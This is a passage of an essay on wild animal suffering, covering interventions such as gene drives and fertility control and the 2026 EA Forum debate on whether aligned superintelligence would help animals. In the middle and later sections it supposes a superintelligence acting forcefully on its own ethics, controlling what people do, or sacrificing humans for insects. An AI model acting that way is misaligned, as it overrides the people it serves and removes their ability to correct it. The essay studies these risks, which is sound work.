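The number of early deaths does not measure the amount of suffering, because a newly hatched fish may not be conscious yet when a larger one swallows it, and a quick death may involve little pain. But fish that die within days could still account for nearly all of what cod ever feel. If young cod can feel and live for three days on average, a million of them would have about three million days of experience in total, while the two that survive for ten years would have about 7,300.

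### Does suffering outweigh enjoyment?

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. He pointed out that most species produce far more young than can survive, and he presumed that an animal that dies before mating experiences more suffering than enjoyment. He also built a mathematical model of how evolution produces feelings. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Groff and Ng restate the model and correct a mistake in it.

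In the model, animals that breed experience enjoyment E, and animals that fail to breed experience suffering S. For each success there are n failures. The contrast between the two feelings motivates animals to breed, but feelings use resources, such as energy in the brain. Natural selection therefore favours the greatest contrast for a given amount of resources. Ng also assumed diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources produces less extra feeling. He concluded that total suffering, n × S, must be greater than E.

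He had noticed an effect that works against this conclusion, but underestimated it. When more animals fail, more of them bear the cost of suffering, so natural selection favours a cheaper and milder kind. The total could go up because more animals suffer, or down because each suffers less. To see how much depends on the details, suppose that the amount of feeling equals the resources spent on it raised to some power. With ten failures for every success, the model gives these results:

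| Power | Suffering of each failure, compared with E | Total suffering of all ten, compared with E |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

All three curves have diminishing returns, yet suffering dominates in the first, equals enjoyment in the second and almost vanishes in the third. Groff and Ng prove that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment if the square of the function that turns resources into feeling also has diminishing returns, but nobody knows whether it does. They also try a logarithmic curve, which fits how people judge the length of lines and how their satisfaction with life rises with income. With this curve, the balance can still go either way, but it shifts towards suffering as the resources available for feelings increase. This suggests that animals with more intense experiences might have worse lives on balance, though Groff and Ng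 offer it only as an illustration.

In a plainer account, *How much do wild animals suffer?*, Groff stresses that the correction removes an argument that nature is mostly bad but doesn't show that it is mostly good. The model is also very simple. It treats every animal that breeds as happy and every animal that doesn't as miserable, but a deer can raise several fawns while parasites torment it. Ng's other argument, from the number of early deaths, survives the correction but depends on a guess about how bad those short lives are.

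It is hard to say what a superintelligence should aim for without knowing whether the average wild animal's life is good or bad. Reducing the number of animals might be a great success if the average life is bad, but a disaster if it is good. Some goals, such as preventing painful diseases, avoid this problem, because a painful disease is bad for the animal that has it, whatever the rest of its life is like.

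### When saving animals from a parasite makes them starve

The New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, is an obvious candidate for eradication. Some ethicists argue that people should eradicate it unless doing so would cause more suffering elsewhere, as it hypothetically could.

Suppose 1,000 deer live on an island with enough plants to feed 1,500 through the winter. Each year they have 500 fawns, and a parasite kills 500 deer before winter comes. The population stays at 1,000, and none of the deer go hungry. If someone eradicates the parasite, all 1,500 deer survive the first winter. The next year they have 750 fawns, which brings the population to 2,250, and 750 deer starve that winter and every winter after. Eradicating the parasite has replaced 500 deaths a year from infestation with 750 from hunger. If the hungry deer also strip the young trees, the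 island will feed fewer deer in future.

This isn't obviously worse. Each year, 1,500 deer survive the winter instead of 1,000, without parasites, and starving may be less painful than an infestation. The answer depends on how bad each death is and on whether ordinary deer life is good, which is Ng's question again. Real herds are more complicated, because hungry deer have fewer fawns, and predators and old age kill some of the adults. But the mechanism affects even simple acts of kindness. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* notes that when people save deer from starving one winter, more deer compete for the same food the next.

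In this example, anyone who foresaw the problem could also solve it. They could give the deer contraceptives so that only enough fawns were born to replace the deer that died of old age, which would prevent both the infestation and the famine.

### Why Delon and Purves think the problem is intractable

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) argue that people can't foresee most of these effects. They agree that suffering gives people a reason to help wild animals. They also accept, as supporters of intervention generally do, that people should intervene only if they are confident they won't make things worse. They claim that no large-scale intervention meets this condition, or will in the foreseeable future.

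Part of their case is people's poor record. Industrial farming, for example, produced dead zones in the sea and washed away topsoil. The rest comes from ecology. An ecosystem can settle into any of several states, and a disturbance can push it suddenly from one to another, often one that is hard to leave. What happens next depends on the ecosystem's history and on exactly which species live there. An ecosystem copes better with disturbance if several species do the same job, because others can take over when one declines. Yet the boldest proposals would remove such backups, for example by stopping predators from hunting.

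Delon and Purves trace the possible consequences of the philosopher Kyle Johannsen's proposal to alter r-strategists genetically so that they have fewer young and fewer of those young die. A species with fewer young recovers more slowly from drought or disease, and could die out. Its predators would also have less to eat. Johannsen therefore suggests engineering plants that predators can live on, but those plants might crowd out others, and the predators might compete with their former prey for food. The climate is also changing, by an amount that depends on decisions people haven't made yet.

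Delon and Purves conclude that large interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it. But not knowing an intervention's side effects isn't enough to justify even odds. If a vaccine is certain to spare animals a painful disease, and its side effects are equally likely to be good or bad, then on average it does good. The case for the vaccine fails only if its side effects are bad more often than good.

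*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), a reply to Delon and Purves, defends interventions that promise large benefits and carry small ecological risks. According to Faunalytics, it discounts the expected benefits when an intervention would disturb an ecosystem heavily, because disturbance tends to favour animals that breed fast and die young. It also gives extra weight to irreversible losses, such as extinctions. The reply objects that the poor record of past interventions comes from projects with economic or conservation goals, which weren't designed to help individual animals. That is a fair point about aims, but those projects also went wrong because people misjudged their effects, which better aims wouldn't have corrected.

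Delon and Purves are tempted to think that more research would hardly help, because we can learn little about the whole planet from small experiments. If they are right, a superintelligence would be limited in much the same way, but it could get much further if the difficulty comes mainly from too little data and too few good models.

### Finding out what animals feel

A superintelligence would first have to establish which animals are sentient. Scientists look for signs such as protecting a wound, learning to avoid harm, accepting some pain to get food, and behaving differently on painkillers. A superintelligence could design better tests and compare nervous systems in far more detail, but it still could not directly observe what a beetle feels, if anything. People can report their experiences, so a good theory of consciousness could start from human brains, but the less an animal resembles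 humans, the more extrapolation the theory would require.

A superintelligence could act without being certain which animals are sentient. *Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch's principle that doubts about sentience shouldn't delay cost-effective ways of preventing serious harm. That principle may be enough to justify a less painful insecticide, but it is much weaker support for rebuilding the world's ecosystems around insects.

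The next task is to measure how well the animals' lives go. Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on wild animal welfare, explains the difficulties in a report on transformative AI, which it defines as AI tools with greater cognitive abilities than the most highly trained people. Researchers don't know how to measure the welfare of most wild species. Signs of stress, an obvious measure, can rise with pleasure as well as pain, and methods that work in a laboratory may not work on animals that can run away.

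Even perfect measurements of pleasure and pain would not settle whether a population is better off. Welfare Footprint's *Beyond Suffering* defines four intensities of pleasure to match its existing method for pain, so that researchers can describe the experiences of a whole population over a given time. Someone would still have to decide how many hours of mild pleasure make up for a minute of agony, and two well-informed minds with different values could disagree about that.

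### Why AI would speed up some of the research first

Wild Animal Initiative expects AI to accelerate research on wild animals unevenly. Theory and modelling would speed up early because they mostly require thinking, and monitoring would probably follow. AI already helps researchers find particular behaviours in long video recordings. Better technology might let satellites track the health of small animals, or let microphones pick up an individual animal's breathing or heartbeat.

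Physiological experiments would lag behind. An AI might suggest that a certain chemical in the blood shows how an animal feels, but someone would have to catch animals, take samples and check whether the chemical tracks their welfare. Welfare measures would therefore be a bottleneck, because even if a satellite could follow every deer in a forest, nobody could tell which movements mean that a deer is doing well without a tested measure.

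According to the report, AI will probably transform technology before it transforms manufacturing. For a while, AI might be very good at building models but have few robots to collect the data those models need. A superintelligence could hire people to do fieldwork, but there might not be enough of them. The report suggests that people who expect powerful AI soon should leave some modelling to it and spend more of their time on experiments and baseline data.

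The gains could still be very large. The report says that AI might solve within a few years problems that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years of research. Its author, the organisation's strategy director, isn't an AI expert and describes these ideas as very early. The timing is therefore a guess, but the order of events is easier to defend, because an AI can copy itself faster than anyone can train field biologists or breed several generations of lizards.

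The lag would also be temporary. A superintelligence could design robots that collect samples, then use those robots to build more. It couldn't speed up a tortoise's life, but it could study thousands of tortoises of different ages at once.

### How far could a superintelligence predict an ecosystem?

Better sensors and models would reduce much of the ignorance that Delon and Purves describe. For example, the history of an ecosystem affects its future, but a mind that knew the history in detail could take it into account. Chaos is a different kind of obstacle, because tiny differences at the start of a chaotic system grow until they change the whole outcome, even if the system's rules involve no randomness.

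If the error in a forecast of an insect population doubles every month, an initial error of 0.1 per cent grows to about 100 per cent after ten months. Making the first count a thousand times more accurate would add only another ten months of useful forecasts, and a million times more accurate would add twenty. Where errors grow this way, even vastly better information extends the forecast only a little. Ecosystems may be less chaotic than this, and some of their features are easier to predict than others.

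A superintelligence may not need exact forecasts, though. It might only need to know roughly how many lizards will starve next summer, not which ones. Averages are often easier to predict than individual events, which is why people can be sure that July will be warmer than January without knowing each day's weather. Predicting averages doesn't help when a small event pushes the whole ecosystem into a different state, because the averages change too.

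A superintelligence could also correct its mistakes as it went along. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, because it keeps measuring the temperature and adjusting the heating. Delon and Purves recommend that people take a similar approach, called adaptive management, starting with small experiments and changing course as they learn. A commenter on *Improving wild animal welfare reliably* suggests removing the causes of suffering in a population one by one, starting with the most severe and checking each step with a population model first. AI that could monitor many animals continuously would make this much more practical.

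But a thermostat works because heating acts quickly and is easy to turn off. If an intervention wipes out a species or turns a forest into grassland, the superintelligence may notice too late to reverse the damage. It could try the intervention on an isolated island first, but some effects appear only after several generations or when many animals can move between habitats.

People's behaviour would also be hard to predict. Delon and Purves quote the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who argues that how people will use a new technology is not just unknown but undetermined, because it depends on decisions they have yet to make. A superintelligence could reduce this uncertainty by controlling what people do, but then the plan's benefits to animals would be far from enough to justify it.

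### How a gene drive could change a whole species

Even with good predictions, a superintelligence would need a way to reach billions of animals that nobody can catch. One approach is to let the animals spread a genetic change themselves by breeding. Animals have two copies of most genes and pass on one at random, so a new gene usually reaches about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive raises that share by carrying instructions for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching place on the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all offspring inherit it.

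A gene drive can spread a gene very quickly, even one that makes animals less likely to survive. If one gene copy in a thousand carries a perfect drive at first, the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, about 98 per cent of copies will carry it after 12 generations. That could take only a few years in mice, but it would take about 300 years in elephants, whose generations are about 25 years apart.

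The philosopher David Pearce wants to use gene drives to reduce suffering throughout nature. One of his examples is SCN9A, a gene that affects how strongly animals feel pain. A drive could spread a version that makes pain milder. BLTC's *Towards a Post-Darwinian Biosphere* sets out the idea and estimates that such a change would cost about $10,000 per species. It estimates that a happy biosphere would cost several hundred million dollars, plus a few million a year to maintain.

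At $10,000 per species, $500 million would pay for 50,000 species, which leaves out most insects. Adding a million insect species would cost another $10 billion, still a small amount for so large a change. But that price seems to cover only making the gene drives, not studying their effects. Pain also protects animals from further injury, and a fox that barely feels a broken leg may keep running on it. And milder pain wouldn't stop the fox from being hungry or afraid.

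Johannsen (2020), in *Editing Nature*, also supports using gene drives to help wild animals, as part of cautious, large-scale assistance. Delon and Purves describe firm limits to the technology. It works only in species that reproduce sexually, which rules out most direct uses against bacteria and viruses. Natural selection may later remove the new trait. Scientists could release a second drive to undo the genetic change, but that wouldn't necessarily bring back other species that had declined in the meantime. Even in a small trial, a drive could spread far beyond the test site.

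A change to one species may also do little good if another takes its place. Reducing Suffering's *Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering?* raises this worry about eliminating mosquitoes, since other insects might feed on the same plants or animals instead. Reducing the total number of animals might require changing how much food plants produce, which would affect almost everything else in the ecosystem.

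Pearce (2016), in *Compassionate biology*, says that people could use gene drives to reduce suffering in nature cheaply, without waiting for "post-human superintelligence". If he is right, the main obstacle is a lack of will, and the suffering of wild animals gives people little reason to build a superintelligence. If Delon and Purves are right that nobody can tell whether the result would be better or worse, deciding which drives to release, if any, is harder than making them, and a superintelligence would be valuable for that decision.

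### Fertility control and redesigned ecosystems

The deer example shows why nearly every plan to keep more animals alive also needs fertility control. People can give animals contraceptives through injections, darts or edible pellets, and with more testing they might use genetic changes to lower fertility. A contraceptive that wears off is easier to reverse than a gene drive, but it takes far more work because someone has to keep giving it to the animals. A superintelligence with enough robots could do this for deer, but trillions of fish would be a much larger task.

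Fertility control would still leave predators, and Pearce wants to change them too. He suggests altering their genes so they no longer hunt, then feeding them cultured meat or changing their bodies so they can live on plants. *Nature without suffering*, a paper by Bruers and colleagues, including Pearce, calls this herbivorisation and argues that it would preserve more biodiversity than other ways of ending predation, such as removing predators. Because more animals would then eat plants, the paper proposes fertility control to protect the vegetation. It presents the project as a possibility for the future, not something people should start now.

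Supplying tigers with food would not be enough to stop them from hunting. Delon and Purves point out that pet cats hunt even when well fed, so a redesigned tiger would also need to lose the urge to chase. Tigers affect where other animals feed and how many survive, and some other process would have to take over those roles. A superintelligence might manage all this, but Sandler and Palmer doubt the result would still be a functioning ecosystem. They think it would be more like a large zoo, with most of the dangerous contact between species removed.

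Even in that zoo, animals would fall ill, have accidents and grow old. Removing predators, parasites and famine could prevent an enormous amount of suffering, but ending it completely would mean looking after every sentient animal for its whole life, changing what animals can feel, or having no sentient animals in the wild. Whether any of this would be morally permissible is a separate question, as is whether a superintelligence would choose to help. Reducing the worst suffering is a much more modest goal, and a superintelligence could make progress on it without solving every problem in ecology.

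### Keeping animals better off

Wild animals would keep evolving after a superintelligence changed them. If most deer had few fawns because of an altered gene, a deer with a mutation that restored normal fertility would leave more descendants, and the mutation would spread. A mutation that restored hunting could spread in the same way among wolves altered not to hunt. Anyone who changed a species for its own good would have to keep checking the species for as long as it existed.

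In *Persistence and reversibility*, a report for Wild Animal Initiative, Eckerström Liedholm (2019) considers how to balance making an intervention last despite natural processes against keeping it reversible in case people learn more or their values change. Gene drives that stay within one area are one possible compromise.

A superintelligence could favor measures that are easy to reverse, because it would be able to keep repeating them. It could give deer contraceptives every year, watch the herd and stop if something went wrong. But the deer would then depend on it. If it broke down or its owners lost interest, the island's deer would soon be having 500 fawns a year again, and without the parasite they would be starving within two years.

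## Would a superintelligence that serves people also help animals?

The island's deer would be safe only as long as someone wanted to keep them safe. A superintelligence that could end suffering in nature would do so if the people in charge of it asked, or if its own values led it to. Being able to help doesn't guarantee that it would, since people could already spare billions of farmed animals a great deal of pain but mostly choose not to.

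In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Michael Dickens (2026) describes two ways to make an artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe, each with a drawback for animals. One is to make it corrigible, meaning that it obeys its masters and lets them change its goals. It would help wild animals if its masters told it to, but few people are interested in helping them. The other is to give it good values and make them permanent. Such an AI might help animals without anyone's permission, but Dickens points out that an AI that acts forcefully on its own view of ethics could cause a catastrophe if its goals were even slightly wrong. He wants factory farming to end, but he isn't sure that anyone should build an AI that would ban it.

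### The debate of March 2026

From 23 to 29 March 2026, users of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". The version in the announcement included the word "probably", meaning a chance of about 70 per cent. In *AGI & Animals*, the thread that opened the discussion, Toby Tremlett (2026) left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined so that participants could argue about what they meant. *Best of*, the organiser's selection of highlights, counts 18 posts written for the week.

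The Forum published the final vote as a chart. Steven Rouk, a participant in Tremlett's thread, wrote that it showed a slight majority disagreeing. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap at "mostly agree".

The positions on this scale are not probabilities. Dickens thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for people. He took "probably" to mean exactly that chance, so he wondered whether to vote in the middle. Jim Buhler, another participant, doesn't believe that AGI would be bad for animals, but he voted for complete disagreement because he disagrees with anyone who claims to know how it would affect them.

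The voters are also unusual, since they chose to take part and Forum users care far more about animals than most people do. In an earlier debate there, 564 people voted on whether an extra $100 million would do more good if spent on animal welfare than on global health. On a scale from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree), the average was 0.70. Even among effective altruists, opinion seems to depend on what people work on. A commenter on the post *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* observed that those who don't focus on animals tend to be nearly certain that AI will end factory farming, while most of those who do think the risk that it will continue is unacceptably high. The commenter, an animal advocate, admitted that advocates may be biased towards thinking their work is still important. People who work on AI may have a similar bias towards thinking that AI will change everything.

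### What people want for animals

In one of the debate's main posts, Eckerström Liedholm estimates that if AGI goes well for people, there is about a 30 per cent chance that it will also go well for animals. He expects that an AGI that is good for people will probably have values close to those of an average person today. In surveys, people express some concern for both farmed and wild animals, but many still buy meat from factory farms. They care even less about animals they regard as pests, such as rats, and mostly ignore suffering that people didn't cause. An AI that copied these values accurately would also ignore that suffering, and its makers would consider it successfully aligned.

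He also thinks that an early AGI would be worse for animals than a late one. If AGI arrives in 5 to 25 years, people will have little time to start caring more about animals before they pass their values on to it. Those values could then become permanent, which is called value lock-in. He is more hopeful if values can still change, because people with more wealth and free time might extend their concern to other species.

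The 30 per cent depends heavily on his definitions. He counts AGI as going well for people if they are at least as well off as they are now. For animals, he requires both a meaningful improvement and more good experiences than bad ones overall. He leans towards thinking that wild animals' experiences are bad on balance today. A superintelligence could therefore halve the suffering in nature and still fail his test, if the remaining suffering outweighed the animals' enjoyment. Someone who accepted all his reasons but asked only whether animals would be better off than they are now could reasonably give a higher number. He reached his figure by starting at 50 per cent, as if he knew nothing, and moving down by judgement.

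His argument about values is also weaker for farmed animals, because they could benefit even if nobody cared about them. Raising a whole animal to eat parts of it is inefficient, and he finds it plausible that cheap cultivated meat will make the practice pointless. In *The future will be weirder than that*, Dickens goes further and sees no plausible future in which AI transforms the world and factory farms survive, because an AI that replaced human labour and judgement everywhere would change how people live far more than a new kind of meat would.

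Several participants said that technology has mostly been bad for animals so far. Industrial progress made people richer but also produced the factory farm. Erich Grunewald replied that this could reverse. He argued that attitudes to animals have improved, but that cheaper meat production has done more harm than the better attitudes have done good. Meat is now nearly as cheap and convenient as it can get, while the alternatives can still improve a lot, so treating animals well should eventually become cheap.

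But efficiency alone doesn't determine what people eat, as the bans on cultivated meat show. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* noted that people could already save a lot of energy by eating soybeans instead of feeding crops to animals, but they want meat. An AI that served these people well might give them a better product or more of what they already buy.

The market is less likely to help wild animals than farmed ones. Cultivated meat could replace chicken farms by being cheaper, but nobody makes money from a field mouse's hunger, so no cheaper product will end it, and help has to come from someone who wants the mouse to be better off.

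### Would wiser people care more?

Supporters of the indirect route can reply that a superintelligence needn't act on what people want today. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. Many people who eat factory-farmed meat dislike what they see when shown a factory farm, so better-informed versions of them might well want to end factory farming.

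A decade ago, Dickens expected researchers to solve alignment in something like this way, and he was fairly confident that the result would include concern for all sentient beings. He is less confident now because he thinks AI companies are instead writing lists of virtues for an AI to uphold, without any settled method for deciding what it should do when a person's wish to eat meat conflicts with an animal's interest in avoiding pain.

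He estimates that there is a 30 per cent chance that people will get enough time to solve alignment thoroughly, either because progress in AI slows down or because they decide to hold off building a superintelligence. He gives another 15 per cent to current techniques, or extensions of them, turning out to work. In most of the remaining futures, misaligned AI kills everyone. He then estimates how good each kind of success would be for animals:

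| How people solve alignment | Chance | Chance that the result is good for animals | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly, after a delay | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| With current techniques | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Either way | 45% | 70% | 31.5% |

The 70 per cent is 31.5 divided by 45, the share of successful futures that are also good for animals. All the inputs are guesses, and Dickens calls the post speculation. His optimism comes mostly from futures in which superintelligence arrives late. If people build it soon with current techniques and it happens to work, he puts the chance that it is good for animals at 50 per cent, and says he has no strong reason to pick another number. The 70 per cent figure is therefore a poor argument for building superintelligence quickly to help animals.

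He thinks the thorough methods are more likely both to make AI safe and to include animals, so people who work on those methods for the sake of humans may also help animals.

### Better for animals than what?

Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate who works on AI, also puts the chance at about 70 per cent. Meat consumption is rising and vegetarianism isn't, and he thinks that without AI, the most advocates could expect by 2100 is more factory farms with fewer cages. In his view, AI gives them their first real hope of seeing factory farming end in their lifetimes.

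He still thinks 70 per cent is far too low to rely on. Many people who work on AI safety would regard a 30 per cent chance of disaster for humanity as a reason to drop everything else, and he wants them to think about animals in the same way. He says even a 10 per cent chance of a bad outcome for animals would justify work specifically to help them. He points out that if AGI had a 70 per cent chance of going well for people, and then a 70 per cent chance of going well for animals, the chance of both would be only 49 per cent.

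Kankyoku says that every AI safety advocate he has met cares deeply about animal suffering and would hate a future full of factory farms. This is encouraging, but those advocates may not be the ones who decide what a superintelligence does. The owners of AI companies, their customers and governments will also have a say. He also worries about asking companies to train AI on particular moral causes. Beth Barnes, who leads the AI testing organisation METR, persuaded him that this could encourage every interest group to make its own demands, and the groups that profit from animals have much more money than those that defend them.

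Buhler instead asks whether preventing an AI catastrophe is good for animals. If a misaligned AI killed or disempowered everyone, animal farming would almost certainly end, so keeping people in charge prolongs farming for at least a while. For this to be good for animals overall, people would have to do enough good for wild animals to outweigh the harm of the extra farming. They might do so on purpose, by intervening in nature, or by accident, by leaving less room for wild animals whose lives are bad. Buhler thinks that neither is safe to assume. There are considerations on both sides, some important ones are surely missing, and he sees little reason to trust people's judgement in weighing the rest more than chance.

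*Best of* praises Buhler's post as an example of equipollence, the old sceptical skill of balancing arguments so evenly that the reader cannot favour either side. But the balance depends partly on which futures are compared. Buhler compares a future in which people control AI with one in which AI has replaced them. The case for the indirect route compares a world with superintelligence to a world without it, and people exist in both. In that comparison, ending factory farming counts as a gain, and there is some evidence about it, such as research lowering the cost of meat alternatives. Buhler's doubts about wild animals remain, because nobody knows whether powerful people would want to help these animals or would do it well.

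If he is right about wild animals, the indirect route is a much less appealing way to help them. Someone who wants to build a superintelligence for their sake has to show that it is more likely to help them than to harm them.

### How suffering in nature could spread

The outcomes considered so far would at worst leave wild animals' lives as they are, but a superintelligence could also make it possible to create far more of these animals. Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes several ways this could happen. People might remake other planets to support forests and animals, because they enjoy nature or think life is worth spreading. They might seed planets with microbes, or carry microbes there by accident on badly cleaned spacecraft, and sentient animals might eventually evolve. A superintelligence might also run detailed simulations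 of Earth's natural history, for research or entertainment. If simulated animals can be sentient, which is controversial, each simulation could repeat the suffering in that history.

Researchers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk. Moret gives some reasons to think that animals and digital minds are more likely victims than people. A population of suffering animals can persist without anyone maintaining it, because hunger, predation and reproduction continue on their own. People in the same position would try to take control of whatever was hurting them, improve their conditions or stop having children. Animals also can't say that they are suffering, so someone who is unsure whether they are might keep treating them the same way.

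A superintelligence can at most end the suffering on Earth, but there may be billions of other planets to which suffering could spread. Eckerström Liedholm points out that this makes an indifferent AI especially dangerous from the viewpoint of people who care most about preventing suffering. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a superintelligence ends all suffering among Earth's wild animals. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, it leaves them alone and helps people to fill 1,000 more planets with similar animals. On average, there would be about ten times as much suffering in nature as there is now (0.01 × 1,001). The numbers are invented, and if the average wild animal has a good life, settling the planets would look very good by the same calculation. Ng's unanswered question about the balance of suffering and enjoyment therefore matters even more if people might take wild animals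 to other planets.

Participants disagreed about which animals people would take to other planets. Kankyoku thought that factory farms were more likely to spread there than wild nature. Another commenter replied that raising animals for food wastes so much energy that nobody able to build an interstellar ship would keep a thousand cows on it to make cheese. Tristan Katz expected settlers to take ecosystems because these help keep the atmosphere breathable. A superintelligence could probably find a simpler way to make oxygen, so that reason may not last, though settlers might still take ecosystems because they love forests.

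### Would anyone spend the resources?

Dickens gives an argument against these fears, though he doesn't claim it is decisive. He asks why people in the distant future would use valuable resources to recreate wild animal suffering when they could use them for so many other things. The argument applies even to an AI that serves only people.

Dickens's argument assumes that wild animals account for most of today's suffering, that the distant future matters enormously, and that suffering does not count for vastly more than happiness. He reasons that a powerful civilisation would spread to every planet it could reach and use the resources there to get what it wanted most. People would mainly want good lives for themselves, their families and their descendants. They also like nature, but on Earth they usually give it up for other things they want, and over the past 200 years they have turned a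 great deal of wild land into farms and cities. Nature produces suffering only as a side effect, whereas people would deliberately design the rest of the universe for happiness. He concludes that this happiness should outweigh whatever suffering remains.

This is a good reason to doubt that most planets would become nature reserves. But if a civilisation settled a billion planets and set aside even one in a million for wildlife, it would create 1,000 new Earths' worth of wild animals. People have cleared many forests, but they have also kept national parks, and they tend to care more about parks once they are rich.

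The argument also doesn't show that anyone would help the animals already living on Earth. When another commenter worried that an ethical superintelligence might kill people to make room for happier beings, Dickens answered that it could let people keep the Earth while giving up very little, since the Earth is a tiny part of the universe. By the same reasoning, people could leave the Earth's wild places as they are while losing little. Competition for resources therefore gives them little reason to change those places, even if it might stop them from creating similar ones on other planets.

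Dickens's conclusion is about total welfare, so it could be true even if a fawn still starves, as long as the happiness of people elsewhere outweighs the fawn's suffering. Anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering will reject his third assumption, and so has no reason to accept his conclusion.

### Giving every sentient being a say

Moret thinks animals shouldn't have to depend on people's goodwill. He proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, which would guide a superintelligence by what all sentient beings would agree they want if they could think for much longer and in better conditions. Yudkowsky's original version includes only the people alive when the AI starts its work.

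Yudkowsky and others have replied that animals don't need to be included directly. They argue that if people ought to care about animals, wiser people would, and so would an AI that followed wiser people's wishes. Moret answers by imagining an AI that follows only what the chief executive of its laboratory would want after ideal reflection. Everybody else would reject this plan, even though a wiser chief executive might decide to treat them well, because it leaves their interests to one person's conscience. He says the same about a plan that consults only men. He argues that animals have even more reason to object, since people have treated them so badly, often just for the taste of meat.

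The designers have to decide whose wishes the AI will study, because it can't work out what those wishes have in common until it knows whose to include. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and estimate what that mind would want if it understood more, without changing the actual animal.

The AI would count the wishes of new beings as soon as they existed. If people wanted to fill a planet with wild animals and the AI began to do it, the first animals would strongly oppose their own suffering, and the AI would change course. Moret thinks this would make s-risks from the AI's own actions almost impossible. He rejects the simpler rule of pleasing whoever will exist after each action, because an AI could satisfy it by creating vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes and then granting those wishes.

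The proposal works only if there is an answer to what a squirrel would want if it could think like a philosopher. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what those wishes would be. He argues that people can't work out their own ideal wishes either, so the squirrel's case is harder only in degree. But a person can recognise some changes as improvements, such as knowing more about factory farming before buying a chicken. A squirrel has no view about whether it should think in words or care about fairness, so the designers would have to decide what an improved squirrel is like. That decision would bring back some of the human judgement that Moret wants to remove.

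Nobody can currently build either version, and Eckerström Liedholm isn't sure even the human version is workable. Moret says that his reasons for including animals could be outweighed in practice and that it isn't clear which version people should try to build.

### When tiny animals outnumber everyone

The main worry about giving animals equal consideration is that there are so many of them. Eckerström Liedholm discusses an objection by Roger Dearnaley, who calls this danger a "tyranny of the tiny". If an AI added up the welfare of all animals, humans might count for so little of the total that it could accept the death of every person as minor damage if this helped it improve the lives of copepods, tiny crustaceans that live in the sea in immense numbers.

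By the rough counts in the last section, there are more than 140 million insects for each person, so insects could outweigh humanity even if each one counts for far less than a person. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that insects can feel, and their feelings would matter a thousandth as much as a person's, together they would still count for about 1,400 times as much as all of humanity.

The objection is strongest against an AI that maximizes total welfare. Moret's AI would instead look for what sentient beings could agree on, and he finds it implausible that including animals would lead it to harm people. A copepod doesn't want anyone dead, but people and insects want to use some of the same land, and people kill insects in enormous numbers to protect crops. The AI would need a rule for settling any conflict between their wishes, and a rule that gave each being equal weight would favour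 the insects every time.

Dickens's answer about leaving people the Earth could help here too. An AI unsure about ethics would have good reason to spare humanity, because it would give up little by doing so. Charlie Guthmann, the commenter he was answering, agreed that this would be prudent but wasn't confident that an AI guided by extrapolated wishes would choose it. Dickens's answer also assumes that the AI can use the rest of the universe. In its first years it might have only the Earth, much of which people occupy.

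Another option is a firm rule that the AI must not kill people, whatever the benefits to others. This would block the worst outcome, but the AI could still make people much poorer for the sake of insects. Eckerström Liedholm wants developers to have an AI consider animal welfare, but he would not make it one of a superintelligence's ultimate goals because of the danger to people. He also suspects that an AI that obeys its makers is easier to build safely than one that pursues an ideal morality. If so, animal advocates who demand the ideal could make things worse for everyone. His approach to animal welfare is safer for people, but it leaves animals relying on human values again, which is why he gives them only a 30 per cent chance.

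### How today's AI models treat animals

Developers' published guidelines have contained little about animals. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. The reviewers also looked at about 70 university courses on the ethics of AI and computing, and none discussed how AI affects animals, although one covered wildlife conservation.

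Anthropic has since added the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" to its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants its AI models to have. The phrase appears in an unordered list of values for Claude to weigh when it decides how to respond, and the other 13 items are about people. Dickens can't tell what this would mean for a much more powerful AI, but he guesses that such an AI wouldn't ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it served.

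AnimalHarmBench tests how much a model's answers risk encouraging harm to animals. Kankyoku reported a significant jump in Claude's scores between its 4.5 and 4.6 generations, around the time Anthropic added the line. He first thought those few words might have had a large effect, but after more research he now credits Anthropic's general approach of teaching Claude broad values instead of mainly training it to be an obedient tool. Comparing two generations can't settle the cause, because a company changes many things about a model at once.

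Kankyoku also led a small team that tested how firmly models maintain their stated concern for animals. Most current models call animal welfare important when asked directly. They differ more in how often they notice that an ordinary request affects animals, and most in whether they maintain their concern when it conflicts with another goal or the user pushes back. Claude 4.6 models held their position better than models from Google's Gemini family and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which tended to give way at the first resistance. The tests were preliminary and covered only a few models.

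These results are a reason to be cautious about relying on what a model says in conversation. Kankyoku suspects that current models have situation-dependent habits more than general values. If he is right, a model could learn to answer an ethics question compassionately and then fail to consider animals during a long practical task. Jasmine Brazilek's post for EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), "Your AI Travel agent would book you a bullfight", describes a test of compassion in AI agents whose tasks don't raise the subject.

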